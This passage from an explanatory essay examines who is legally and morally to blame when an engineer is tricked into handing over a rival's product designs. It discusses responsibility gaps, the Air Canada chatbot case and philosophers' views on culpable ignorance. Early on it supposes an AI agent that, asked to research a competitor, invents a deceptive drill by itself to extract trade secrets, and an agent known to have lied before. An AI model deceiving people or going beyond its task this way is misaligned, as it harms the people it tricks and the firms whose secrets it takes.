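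The law is harder to apply when no human wanted a theft. Suppose a pump company tells an AI agent to find out all it can about a rival's next product, and the agent invents the drill by itself. The engineer is innocent, and the company's managers may have expected only a search of trade magazines. No court can imprison the agent, and the doctrine of innocent agency requires a guilty person behind the innocent one. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm caused by learning machines whose behaviour nobody could predict.

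Prosecutors might still argue that the managers were reckless if they knew that their agent had lied to people before and let it continue. Even without a crime, the company that lost its designs could sue for negligence or misuse of trade secrets. Companies also cannot easily avoid responsibility for what their software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the airline had to pay.

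It is less clear when the model's developer should pay, and *Gavalas v. Google* may depend on whether product liability law covers what a chatbot writes. New EU rules will explicitly treat software as a product under product liability law from December 2026. The rules cover deaths, injuries and some property damage, but only individuals can claim, so a company would not be compensated for stolen designs.

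### Whether she should have checked

A person can be legally innocent and still be partly to blame. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagines a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship. He doubts that it is safe, but talks himself out of his doubts and sincerely believes the ship is safe by the time it sails. When it sinks, Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived. The engineer had no doubts to suppress. If she had felt uneasy about the folder's address and dismissed the feeling because she wanted to be helpful, she would have been more like the shipowner.

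The philosopher Gideon Rosen is more lenient. He argued in 2004 that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance is her fault. It is her fault only if she earlier did something she knew was wrong, such as skipping a check she knew she ought to make. On this view, many victims of deception are blameless, particularly those who suspect nothing.

George Sher thinks this excuses too many people. In *Who Knew?* (2009), he describes a woman who collects her children from school, is distracted by a problem there, and forgets the family dog in her hot car. She never decided to neglect the dog, but most people would still hold her responsible. Sher argues, roughly, that she is responsible because she fell below a standard that applied to her, and the lapse came from her own character and habits of mind.

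If Sher is right, the engineer can be to blame without having suspected anything, but only if she fell below a reasonable standard. Whether she did depends partly on how her employer had acted. If the company had announced that no drill would ever use real designs, then not phoning the security office was a lapse. If it regularly ran secret tests and scolded people who spoiled them, it had taught her to go along with requests like this one. The Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly about Air Canada's customer, and saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the airline's website against another.

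It would be unfair to blame her for failing to sense the deception, because she could not have learned who owned the folder through introspection. A one-minute phone call would have been enough to find out. Even if she should have made that call, her failure to do so does not make the thief less guilty. Her employer could reasonably give her a warning and press for charges only against him.
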